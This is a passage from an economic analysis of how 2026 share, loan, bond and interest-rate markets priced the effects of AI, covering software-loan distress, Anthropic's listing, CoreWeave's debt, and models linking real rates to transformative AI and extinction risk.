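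Gong studied 31 listed companies. Eight were suppliers such as IBM and Accenture, 16 were banks, insurers and payment companies that probably use old systems, and seven were large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe. Gong used the average return of those seven as the market return, and estimated each company's normal returns from about 100 trading days ending 20 days before the event. The table shows the average abnormal return from the day before each event to the day after it.

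| Event | Suppliers | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on AI coding for service companies | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: market reaction to Anthropic's COBOL claims | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The large February result depends on the choice of window. If the window starts on 24 February, the suppliers lost only 0.9% and the banks gained 0.3%. About 5.5 points of the suppliers' fall therefore came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the COBOL claims. Gong probably dated the event a day late, a common problem when news spreads over a weekend and a Monday. Over the longest window, from three days before to three days after, the suppliers lost 7.6%.

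Gong then compared companies on the February date, allowing for how often their official filings mentioned old systems. Suppliers' abnormal returns were 2.6 percentage points lower, with a t-statistic of −1.95, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample this small, about 2.05. The calculation may also overstate the strength of the result, because it treats the companies as independent, and eight companies in the same trade tend to fall together on the same day. The number of mentions in filings had no reliable effect.

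Gong predicted that companies using old systems would gain from cheaper modernisation, but on average they lost on all three dates. Investors may have thought the disruption would cost banks more than it saved them, or they may have been selling financial shares for unrelated reasons.

The study also cannot measure the fall in software shares, because software companies are its benchmark. If AI news pushed down Salesforce and Adobe, the study overstates how well the companies in the other groups did. In late February, abnormal trading in the benchmark shares was almost as heavy as in the suppliers' shares, which suggests that the news affected them too. The plug-ins of 30 January also fall outside all three windows, so Gong's test provides little evidence about the largest price move of the period.

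An event study can also miss what investors learn between announcements, and that learning mattered for the AI-sensitive shares that Borri and colleagues followed. Software shares, too, were already falling in late 2025.

### The recovery in shares

The software fund rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October, when it closed at $111.31. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose 13% over the same period, so software beat the general market by about 25%. The software fund was then 5% above its price at the start of the year but slightly below its price a year earlier.

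Ehsan argues that companies will probably buy AI inside the programs they already use, because those programs hold their data, permissions and audit records. An existing supplier can add AI to its contract, while a newcomer first has to win the customer. Ives made a similar argument in February, and it became more popular as prices rose.

Reported results explain little of either move. Avalos and colleagues, whose data end in 2025, write that AI had made software revenue less certain even where reported earnings did not yet show it. Ehsan attributes most of the rebound to investors paying more for similar expected earnings. Even if expected earnings had risen 10% in six months, which would be fast, investors would have had to pay 29% more per dollar of expected earnings to account for the rebound.

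The companies least likely to be in trouble have since reported good results. *Stress in the system* (Peck and Phillips, 2026), an Axios markets newsletter, reports that Microsoft beat analysts' forecasts for sales and earnings in the quarter to 30 September. *The Lincoln Private Market Index Rises 2.8% in Q3* (2026), from Lincoln International, an investment bank that values private companies, reports that those companies' earnings were still growing. Chegg's revenue, by contrast, shrank 40% in a year. The good results can't show that the April fear was unfounded, since gas shares also recovered within a year, decades before electricity took over the lighting market.

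### The loans kept falling

Software companies were among the favourite purchases of private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. The acquired companies owe that money, mainly as leveraged loans or private credit. Leveraged loans go to heavily indebted companies with weak credit ratings, and investors trade them. In private credit, funds lend directly to companies and rarely sell the loans.

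Yields on traded software loans rose from around 9% early in the year to more than 13% in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears*. The article names no source for these figures, but loan prices make them plausible. Traded software loans were priced at about 86 cents on the dollar in mid-2026, Marina Lukatsky of the data company PitchBook told Lauricella in *PitchBook’s Lukatsky on Where Cracks Are Appearing in Private Credit*. A loan that pays 8% a year and falls due in four years is worth 97 cents on the dollar at a yield of 9% and 85 cents at 13%.

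Loan distress followed the same trend. Investors usually call a loan distressed when it trades below 80 cents on the dollar. Peck and Phillips report from PitchBook data that $131 billion of American leveraged loans were distressed by October, or 8.3% of the market, up from 4.3% at the end of 2025. Software accounted for 32% of the distressed loans but only 12% of the market. If both percentages are by value, about $42 billion of software loans were distressed, or roughly 22% of all traded software loans, compared with about 6% of other loans. The $42 billion is slightly more than the record of $40.5 billion that EconoTimes gives for March.

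EconoTimes reports that software loan prices improved after the spring as worries about AI eased, and then fell again. In October, software shares were up for the year, while more than a fifth of software loans were in distress. This comparison uses October because there is a newer figure for loans, from late November, but no equally recent one for the software fund.

Lenders also became reluctant to make new software loans. Software's share of private lending to companies owned by private equity firms fell to 15% by value in 2026, from 22% in 2025 and 27% at the recent peak, according to Vukelj (2026) in *Private Credit*. In most of the deals, lenders refinanced or extended loans they already held. Good borrowers could still get loans. Highspot and Seismic, two sales-software companies, borrowed more than $600 million for their merger at 4.75 points over the base rate, while a company whose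 expense software looked easier for AI to replace paid 6.5 points.

### Weaker companies, more debt

Shareholders and lenders mostly price different companies. Share funds hold listed companies, while private equity firms own 84% of the software companies with stressed loans. Avalos and colleagues studied business development companies, American funds that lend to small and medium-sized private businesses and must publish their loans. These funds had lent about $115 billion to software companies, about three quarters of it to makers of general office and workflow tools, which AI can most directly replace.

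Private equity owners also put more debt on the companies they buy. Suppose a company earns 100 a year before interest and owes 700. At 9% interest it pays 63 a year, and at 13% it would pay 91, leaving only 9 for tax, investment or a bad year. A company that earns the same 100 but owes only 100 would pay 13 a year at 13%. Even if investors expect the same modest loss of customers at both companies, lenders to the first will mark its loan down sharply while shareholders in the second hardly react.

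Stronger software borrowers pay only a little more than borrowers in other industries, which is consistent with debt and weakness explaining much of the discount on software loans. A debt specialist told Octus, a credit research company, that successful software businesses with little debt pay 0.5 to 1 percentage point more than before the AI scare. Their loans trade at 96 or 97 cents, compared with 100 in other industries. The average software loan was 14 cents below full value in mid-2026, so the discount on strong borrowers' loans is only about a quarter of the average. A study by the data company LSEG similarly concluded that the market may have oversold loans to strong and middling software borrowers but priced loans to the weakest about fairly.

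### Interest rates

Most leveraged loans have floating rates, so borrowers pay more when rates rise, as they did in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that riskier private companies with such debt were less able to pay the interest. Apollo, a large lender, blames the distress in software on both AI and high rates in *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse*. The investment chief of the hedge fund firm Davidson Kempner did the same in November, according to 智通财经's *AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力!* (2026).

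At the end of 2025, distressed loans made up 4.3% of the whole market, so at most about 5% of loans outside software were distressed. By October 2026 that share was about 6%. Higher interest rates can explain this rise, but fear of AI replacing software cannot easily do so. The average software yield also rose, but EconoTimes puts the wider loan market's yield at just under 10% early in the year and reports that the gap between software and that market later grew to more than three percentage points. If software loans yielded a little over 13% in November, the rest of the market still yielded about 10%, so general interest rates explain little of the rise in the software yield.

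Weak borrowers outside software are in trouble too. Apollo's *Higher for Longer Hits the Lowest Rated* puts yields on the lowest-rated companies' debt at around 15%, while the rest of the credit market is calm. Private credit defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter, with healthcare hit hardest, according to Noto's *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (2026). Most were breaches of loan conditions rather than missed payments. High rates and weak balance sheets therefore probably account for much of the distress, and AI for most of the extra distress in software.

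### A lender's gain is capped

In the first quarter of 2026, private lenders marked down their software shares more sharply than their software loans, according to Octus. They had evidently lowered their estimate of what the companies were worth, rather than only becoming less certain about it. Greater uncertainty alone can lower a loan's price, because a lender never gets more than the sum owed, but it should have raised the price of the shares. Listed shares were also falling at the time, and it would be informative to see whether lenders wrote the private shares back up after April.

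The cap matters more for listed companies during the recovery. A shareholder in a software company that successfully adds AI to its products may earn a great deal, and an index of such shares includes the winners' full gains.

### The refinancing date

Fear of AI arriving in 2035 can lower the price of a loan due in 2028, because borrowers rarely repay such loans from earnings. They usually take out a new loan, so the old lender gets paid only if a new one believes the company will last another five to seven years. Mall owners also needed new loans to repay old ones in 2022.

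Software loans are coming due unusually close together. Private equity firms bought many software companies between 2020 and 2022, when interest rates were very low, often with seven-year loans. EconoTimes counts $65 billion of traded software loans due in 2028 and 2029, about $45 billion of them rated B- or lower, which is deep in the speculative range. S&P Global, which counts a wider range of software debt, puts the total for the same two years at about $386 billion. When software shares were near their low, Bloomberg's *Private Markets’ Software Pain Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (2026) reported more than $200 billion of lower-rated technology debt due through 2028.

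Shareholders have no such deadline. If a listed company with little debt loses customers for two years and then wins them back, its owners can wait. An indebted company that is still losing customers when its loans come due in 2028 may default, even though its business would have recovered. Loan prices therefore reflect the risk of temporary damage from AI around the time the debt is due, as well as the risk of permanent displacement.

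### Slow private valuations and nervous buyers

Private credit showed fewer signs of trouble than traded loans. At the end of 2025, less than 1% of software loans in the funds that Avalos and colleagues studied were behind on payments, a smaller share than among the funds' other loans. Software borrowers also paid about the same spread as other borrowers. But fund managers estimate the value of their own loans, and lenders may let a struggling borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying it, which hides trouble for a while.

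Private values have moved more slowly than market prices. Octus found that they fell less than traded loan prices in the first quarter of 2026, and Lukatsky made the same observation in mid-year. Investors in the lending funds seem to have noticed this lag. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) reports that the shares of funds with many software loans had underperformed those of funds with few by about five percentage points since October 2025. Avalos and colleagues found no discount for software-heavy funds in price-to-dividend ratios at the end of 2025, so the gap may have opened mostly in early 2026.

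Slow valuation cannot explain why shares and traded loans disagree, since both have market prices. But it means the gap between shareholders' and lenders' views may be larger than the private figures imply. More recent private data show gradual strain. The share of defaulted loans in pools of loans to mid-sized American companies rose from 0.43% to 0.65% in a year, according to S&P figures quoted in *美國私有信貸曝險升高 軟體與科技業面臨債務到期潮* (吳, 2026). Software and IT services make up about 20% of those pools.

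Some of the fall in traded loan prices may also come from a shortage of buyers. Lukatsky says individual investors have been withdrawing money from private credit funds, which then buy fewer loans. In early 2026, one large fund exceeded its usual quarterly limit on withdrawals to pay these investors. Lenders also expect to recover less from troubled companies, because more borrowers now avoid bankruptcy through restructuring deals that can be bad for lenders. Neither effect is a forecast about AI, though AI fears prompted some of the withdrawals.

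### Which outcomes would show who is right

Differences between the companies explain most of the disagreement. The share fund is priced as if large listed software companies will mostly keep their customers, and software loans are priced as if many small, indebted ones won't be able to refinance. Both forecasts could turn out to be right. The table lists outcomes that would count for or against each price.

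| By | Outcome that favours the share price | Outcome that favours the loan price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2028, after most listed companies report on 2027 | Existing customers spend at least as much as a year earlier, and the number of seats holds up | Customers of private software companies spend less, and the companies' earnings no longer cover a new loan's interest |
| End of 2028 | Listed software companies have kept growing without cutting prices heavily | Many owners of the roughly $40 billion of traded software loans due that year default, or delay repayment by adding interest to the debt |
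| End of 2029 | Investors still pay about as much for each dollar of earnings as in October 2026 | Software loans have lost about 8% more of their value to defaults than other loans |

The 8% in the last row comes from the yields. Without defaults, a software loan at 13% grows by 44% in three years, and another loan at 10% grows by 33%. The software lender earns less only if defaults take more than about 8% of the money. If a lender loses half of each defaulted loan, that means about one software loan in six defaulting, in addition to the default rate on other loans. Somewhat fewer defaults would not prove lenders wrong, because part of the extra yield pays them for taking the risk.

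Loan extensions complicate the test. In 2026 the software companies Proofpoint and Sophos both postponed repayment of loans, $4.3 billion for Proofpoint and $1.66 billion plus €450 million for Sophos. An extension can be a sensible deal with a healthy company or a way to avoid recording a default. A useful rule would count an extension as a failure for the lender if the borrower stops paying cash interest, or if the owner puts in no new money while the loan's price stays below 80 cents on the dollar.

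Some evidence will arrive sooner. If software loans still yield three points more than other loans after interest rates fall, lenders were worried about more than rates. If the gap closes as rates fall, much of the software discount reflected the companies' debt. The clearest test of the fear about AI is to compare software borrowers with equally rated, equally indebted companies in other industries. If the software companies defaulted more often and their revenue fell, lenders would have correctly forecast displacement. If they defaulted more often but their revenue held up, lenders would have correctly forecast the losses but not their cause.

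## Share and bond prices of the companies building AI

Investors sold software shares in early 2026 because AI might take over work that companies buy software to do. If it does, the companies building AI could collect some of the earnings that software companies lose. By the end of the year, investors were paying very high prices for the companies building AI.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the first major AI lab to do so. Anthropic (2026) reports selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion in total. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. OpenAI had lowered the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate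 $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports.

### The profits behind the prices

If a buyer of Anthropic's shares wants to earn 8% a year and the company pays no dividends for ten years, the company must be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.08¹⁰, or $3.8 trillion, in 2036. Buyers who expect 4% growth from then on would pay 25 times earnings, so Anthropic must earn about $151 billion a year by 2036. If there is an even chance that the shares end up worthless, it must earn about $302 billion a year in the good outcome.

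$151 billion is roughly half a percent of American GDP, which is about $31.5 trillion. Anthropic could earn that much by taking business from software companies, consultancies and rival labs, so its price can be very high even if investors expect the economy to grow no faster than before.

This explanation works less well for the stock market as a whole, because listed companies cannot all gain by taking business from one another. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the S&P 500 traded at 94 times its yearly dividends in May 2026, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They use a real discount rate of 8%, which combines a 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds with 5 points for the risk of shares. If the price equals D/(r − g), the dividend yield equals the discount rate r minus the dividend growth rate g, so dividends must grow by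 about 7% a year after inflation, forever. By comparison, Shiller used a thirty-year growth rate of 2.5% to value the index in 2013.

The economist Dean Baker argues that current share prices make sense only if economic growth increases enormously, and doubts that it will. But the estimate that dividends must grow by 7% a year to justify those prices depends heavily on two assumptions, one about share buybacks and one about the extra return investors require for taking risk. Buybacks raise the dividend on each remaining share even if total profits don't grow. If companies spend as much on buybacks as on dividends, total dividends need to grow by only 5.9% a year. The extra return for risk matters more. Investors content to earn 0.9 percentage points more than on government bonds would pay 94 times annual dividends for shares whose dividends grow by 2.5% a year, so the high price could reflect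 confidence about risk instead of a forecast of faster growth.

### Working backwards from AI investment

Wachter and Wachter, one of whom works at the investment firm Point72, get most of their evidence from what AI companies spend. A company that buys data centres presumably expects to earn back their cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' own forecasts and analysts' estimates point to $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

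In the model, companies add capital until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover its required return and depreciation, so the amount of capital they want rises in proportion to productivity. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would just maintain a stock worth $620 billion. If productivity rose 2.69-fold, the companies would want a stock of $1,667 billion. Closing that gap would cost $1,047 billion, and replacing worn-out equipment would cost another $155 billion in the first year and $417 billion in each of the next three. The total, $2,452 billion, is what the five companies are expected to spend from 2024 to 2027. Their spending therefore makes sense if managers believe AI has made their AI businesses about 2.7 times as productive.

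AI accounted for only about 3% of output before the boom, so this jump adds just 5% to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get larger figures by assuming a 50% chance of another equally large jump in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

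The 50% figure was chosen because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty. No price or investment plan implies it, so the investment data support only the 5% figure. Even that is far above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI can do and expected it to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Telecommunications companies, for example, laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each AI company may also be investing as if it will win a market that not all five can win. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, so all five are making large bets. A monopolist, by contrast, would invest less than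 its productivity would justify, to keep its prices high.

Their work also gives a reason not to infer growth from the level of share prices. When they work out interest rates and risk premiums, they assume that people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year. Total wealth is then 49.5 times yearly consumption in every scenario, with or without AI, because faster growth and heavier discounting exactly cancel out. An investor in that economy could not tell from the value of the market whether an AI boom was coming.

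### Shares as insurance

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares because the shares would do well just when AI took their jobs. Chen (2026) models this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. According to the preface, one proposition, about whether households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. The results on prices do not depend on it.

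In 2012 the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas published work on displacement risk, the risk that innovation enriches newcomers at the expense of existing workers and shareholders. Much of the gain from future inventions will go to people who have not yet started their companies, so nobody can buy shares in those companies today. Shares in existing growth companies are the closest substitute, and investors accept lower average returns on them because they offer some protection against displacement.

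Gârleanu and his colleagues model a steady stream of innovation. Chen replaces it with a sudden AI "singularity" that has a small chance of happening each year. When it happens, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies jump from 15% to 32% of the economy, and because the economy also grows, they become 3.2 times as large. Other companies' dividends grow by only 20%.

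A household values an extra dollar more after losing a quarter of its consumption. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, a dollar after the singularity is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as a dollar in an ordinary year. AI shares pay the most when the household most needs the money, so it bids up their price in advance. The table gives the resulting share prices as multiples of yearly dividends. The first row follows from setting the chance of a singularity to zero in Chen's formula.

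| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes human extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Most of the increase comes from the shares' value as insurance. If the household valued a dollar after the singularity the same as any other dollar, the same model with a 1% chance would price AI shares at only about 11.8 times dividends. Extinction risk lowers the price because nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

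This result depends on households being unable to buy some stakes in AI companies. In the model, founders and early investors own those stakes and receive much of the gain from the singularity. If households could buy these stakes too, they would share in the gain and not become poorer. By Chen's formulas, AI shares would then trade at about 9.1 times dividends and other shares at about 8.8, so the premium would almost disappear.

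Anthropic's listing opened a small part of this closed market. The company had about 18 billion shares, judging by its value at the first day's closing price, and it sold roughly 6% of them to the public. If Chen is right, wider access to the labs should lower the premium on AI shares that were already listed, such as chip makers'. But the companies that gain most from AI may not exist yet, in which case investors cannot buy their shares.

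The evidence for the insurance explanation is thin. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which resembles the premium in the model. But technology companies' earnings also grew faster, and both indexes mix AI companies with others. The model's multiples are far below the 94 times dividends that investors pay for the S&P 500. Finally, investors should earn less on average from shares that insure them, but Borri and colleagues found that the shares that rose most with AI use earned much more than others between 2024 and 2026. Two years of unexpectedly good news about AI could hide a low expected return, so this finding does not refute the model.

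Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion from Chen about risk because their typical investor gains from an AI boom. Shares that do well in a boom pay off when these investors are already rich, so they demand a higher return to hold them, by up to about 3 percentage points at moderate risk aversion. Chen's typical investor loses from a boom and accepts a lower return on shares that do well in one. The same expected event can therefore raise or lower the price of each dollar of expected AI profits, depending on whether shareholders expect to gain from it themselves.

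In Chen's model, a 1% chance of a singularity each year, or about 10% over a decade, is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others. The premium also depends on politics. In a more extreme version of the model, total consumption grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before, even with more than a quarter of the money wasted. If investors expected such a tax, they would pay less for AI shares, even if they expected AI to change the economy just as much.

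### A boom and a bust without irrationality

Shares in innovative companies have often soared and then collapsed. Pástor and Veronesi show that this could happen even with careful investors, though many people take it as proof that investors were foolish.

In one model of technology adoption, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity, or whether it will lower it. People learn by using it on a small scale. Adoption across the economy cannot be undone, and they choose it only if the expected gain covers the cost of converting and the risk of being wrong.

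At first, good news about the technology pushes up the innovators' share prices. But it also makes large-scale adoption more likely, which increases economy-wide risk and so raises discount rates. Discount rates rise most for the innovators because their shares move most closely with the technology's success.

A rise in the discount rate can outweigh good news about growth. For example, a share that will pay a dividend of 1 next year, growing at 7% a year, is worth about 33 at a discount rate of 10%. If good news raises expected growth to 8%, the price climbs to 50. If wider adoption then raises the discount rate to 12%, the price falls to 25, even though investors still expect faster growth than they did at the start.

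Investors in the model never expect such a crash, and on average they earn a fair return. The pattern appears only when historians look back at the technologies that succeeded.

The internet boom fits this account in several ways. Shares of both new and old companies reached their low in 2002. By that year, volatility had tripled since 1997 on the Nasdaq and doubled on older American exchanges. Productivity growth then accelerated sharply. Pástor and Veronesi date the large-scale adoption of railroads to around 1857, when railroad shares fell further than others, soon after lines began to extend west of the Mississippi.

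These dates are partly circular, because the model places large-scale adoption at the time when prices are lowest. A banking panic in 1857 could also explain that year's fall. The later acceleration in productivity is better evidence, since it does not come from share prices. It shows that a crash in innovators' shares can come just before a technology has its largest effects, but not that a rising discount rate caused the crash.

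### CoreWeave's bonds and the Bank of England's warning

AI companies have also borrowed heavily. One of the riskiest large borrowers is CoreWeave, a "neocloud" that buys Nvidia chips, largely on credit, and rents out their computing power. Its shares fell by more than 15% on 14 October 2026, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16% the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) reports that the average yield on speculative-grade bonds was 8.41%.

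Lenders had been much calmer in the summer. In June, CoreWeave sold bonds at a yield of 9.675% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). That same month, a company building a data centre for CoreWeave borrowed at 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, 2026). Lenders thus gained and then lost confidence in CoreWeave's business within a year. In early November, the yield on its bond due in 2032 was still above 16% (Owen, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, 2026). The bond pays 9.625% interest, so it was worth about 77 cents on the dollar.

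Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 1,000 basis points, or $10 a year for every $100 of debt. BNN Bloomberg reported that this price implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. That figure follows if lenders expect to lose half their money in a default. An insurer then breaks even at a yearly default rate of 20%, which gives a five-year probability of 1 − e^(−5 × 0.2), or 63%. If lenders expected to lose three quarters of their money, the same price would imply a 49% chance. Both probabilities are inferred from prices, so the actual odds are probably lower.

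CoreWeave's finances explain much of this fear. Analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion on revenue of nearly $13 billion in 2026, while it planned to invest $35 to $39 billion. It had about $50 billion of debt, and refinancing all of it at 16% would cost $8 billion a year in interest, more than 60% of its expected revenue.

*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no clear trigger for the fall on 14 October. High inflation figures that morning had briefly pushed up government bond yields. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally.

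A fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds is also a poor measure of doubt about AI, because its lenders could lose money either from weak demand for AI or from rapid progress in hardware. New generations of chips make its existing ones less valuable, and it may have to borrow more to replace them.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". One circular arrangement is Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, which borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank put the debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest cloud companies at more than $4 trillion. The Bank expected those companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before.

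The Bank warns about what would happen if expected AI revenues fell, but does not predict that they will. In its report, it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. Hedge funds had already made some price swings larger by cutting their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited. In the week of Anthropic's listing, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value and then recovered part of it. Earlier in the month, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had said that late profits alone could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A company with large debts can fail even if its forecast of AI's eventual effects is right.

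### Why a crash would not show that AI's effects are small

Competition can pass most of the benefits of a technology to its users. Railways and electric light both spread across Britain even though many early investors lost more than half their money. If AI labs cut their prices to win customers from each other, they could earn little while the companies using their models became much more productive.

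A modest change in the odds of a singularity could also lower share prices. In Chen's model, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5% lowers the price of AI shares by about 42%, though the chance over the next decade would still be about 5%. Better access to private AI companies, or a credible promise to compensate people who lose their income, would also lower the price. A greater risk of extinction would lower it too, even though extinction is the largest effect AI could have.

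In a crash of AI shares, customers' behaviour would be more informative than the fall in prices. If use of AI and spending on it kept rising, the most likely causes of the crash would be lower profit margins, higher discount rates or too much debt. If customers cut their spending because AI did not help them, the crash would be good evidence that managers had overestimated the rise in productivity.

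A crash could still reduce or delay AI's effects by cutting off money for new data centres. The railway companies that disappointed their shareholders left track that people could use for decades. AI equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year would be worth only about a third of its original cost after four years, so a data-centre boom would leave much less of lasting value unless investment continued.

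## The level of long-term interest rates

Share prices are an awkward guide to how much AI will change the whole economy, because they also depend on which companies earn the profits. Government bonds avoid this problem because their payments are fixed. In a January 2023 online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, are therefore a better place to look for a forecast of transformative AI.

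"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" considers AI that makes the world economy grow by 30% a year or more, and AI that drives humanity extinct. Expecting either should raise real interest rates today. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in a few years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

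### How the formula works

Consider a household that lends one more dollar for a year. It gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets back 1 + r dollars, provided it is still alive to spend them. It has lent the right amount when the two are worth the same to it:

1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

C₀ and C₁ are its consumption this year and next, and E is the average over possible futures. The last factor is the value of an extra dollar next year relative to an extra dollar now, which is below one if the household expects to be richer. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve, taking logarithms of both sides gives

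r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Growth, g, is the mean yearly rise in the logarithm of consumption. The effect of growth on the rate depends on γ, which measures how much people dislike unequal consumption over time. With γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a household once its consumption has doubled, and with γ = 2, a quarter as much. Uncertainty about growth, σ, lowers the rate because people save more to guard against bad years.

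With γ = 1, ρ = 1%, no extinction risk and no uncertainty, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 10% growth gives 11%. The real rate depends heavily on γ. The usual estimates correspond to values of γ between 0.5 and 5, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the post. The table keeps ρ at 1%.

| Growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
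|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 151% |

The rates in the last column look too high even for ordinary times, since the real yields that Chow and colleagues collected never exceeded 5%. But in every column, explosive growth would push rates far above anything on record.

Uncertainty about growth can offset the effect of faster expected growth on real interest rates. Suppose growth averages 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With γ = 1, uncertainty lowers the real rate by only 2 points, to 9%. With γ = 5, it lowers the rate by 50 points, to 1%.

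Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate, whatever the value of γ. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, so it adds about one percentage point to a ten-year yield. The risk of a catastrophe that ruins people without killing them would lower the rate, because people would save to prepare for it.

### Odds instead of certainties

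Few investors are certain of explosive growth, and a chance of it raises bond yields much less than certainty would. Suppose there is an 80% chance that growth will be 2% a year for ten years and a 20% chance that it will be 10%, with γ = 1 and ρ = 1% as before. If growth is 2%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 74 cents today. If growth is 10%, it is worth 33 cents. The probability-weighted average is 66 cents, which implies a yield of 4.2%, compared with 3% if 2% growth were certain.

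A 20% chance of a boom would raise the ten-year yield to at most 5.2%, even if the boom made people so rich that an extra dollar was worth nothing to them. A 20% chance of extinction would also raise it to 5.2%, which is why Andrews and Farboodi treat the two extremes together.

Yields on bonds of different maturities can also show when investors expect a change. If everyone were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in 25 years, a 20-year bond would still yield 3%, but a 30-year bond would yield 7.7%.

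### Evidence from 89 countries

It is hard to check whether faster growth goes with higher real rates. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises rates slows the economy, so high rates often go with low growth. The effect in the formula should appear only over longer periods. Earlier researchers also had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which works badly when inflation is changing fast.

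Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which some governments have sold for 20 to 40 years. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they took ordinary ten-year bond yields and subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation and an allowance for the risk of government default. They then compared these real rates with the same forecasters' predictions of growth over the next ten years.

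Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were 0.60 points higher. In the wider sample they were only 0.19 points higher, perhaps because of errors in measuring inflation and default risk. Chow and colleagues trust comparisons of changes more than comparisons of levels. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about 0.53. If the formula is right, that average is an estimate of γ. A rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would then raise real rates by about 4 points, compared with 8 points if γ were 1.

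The result is consistent in direction, but expected growth explains at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. To keep out periods of turmoil, Chow and colleagues also excluded cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys. The main estimates therefore come from small revisions to growth forecasts, and the argument about AI extends them to a jump of 28 points. A test that used announcements of new patents to show that growth expectations cause higher rates was still unfinished in 2023.

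"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" finds almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so it draws on studies of how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not show how much interest rates would move if everyone faced the same risk.

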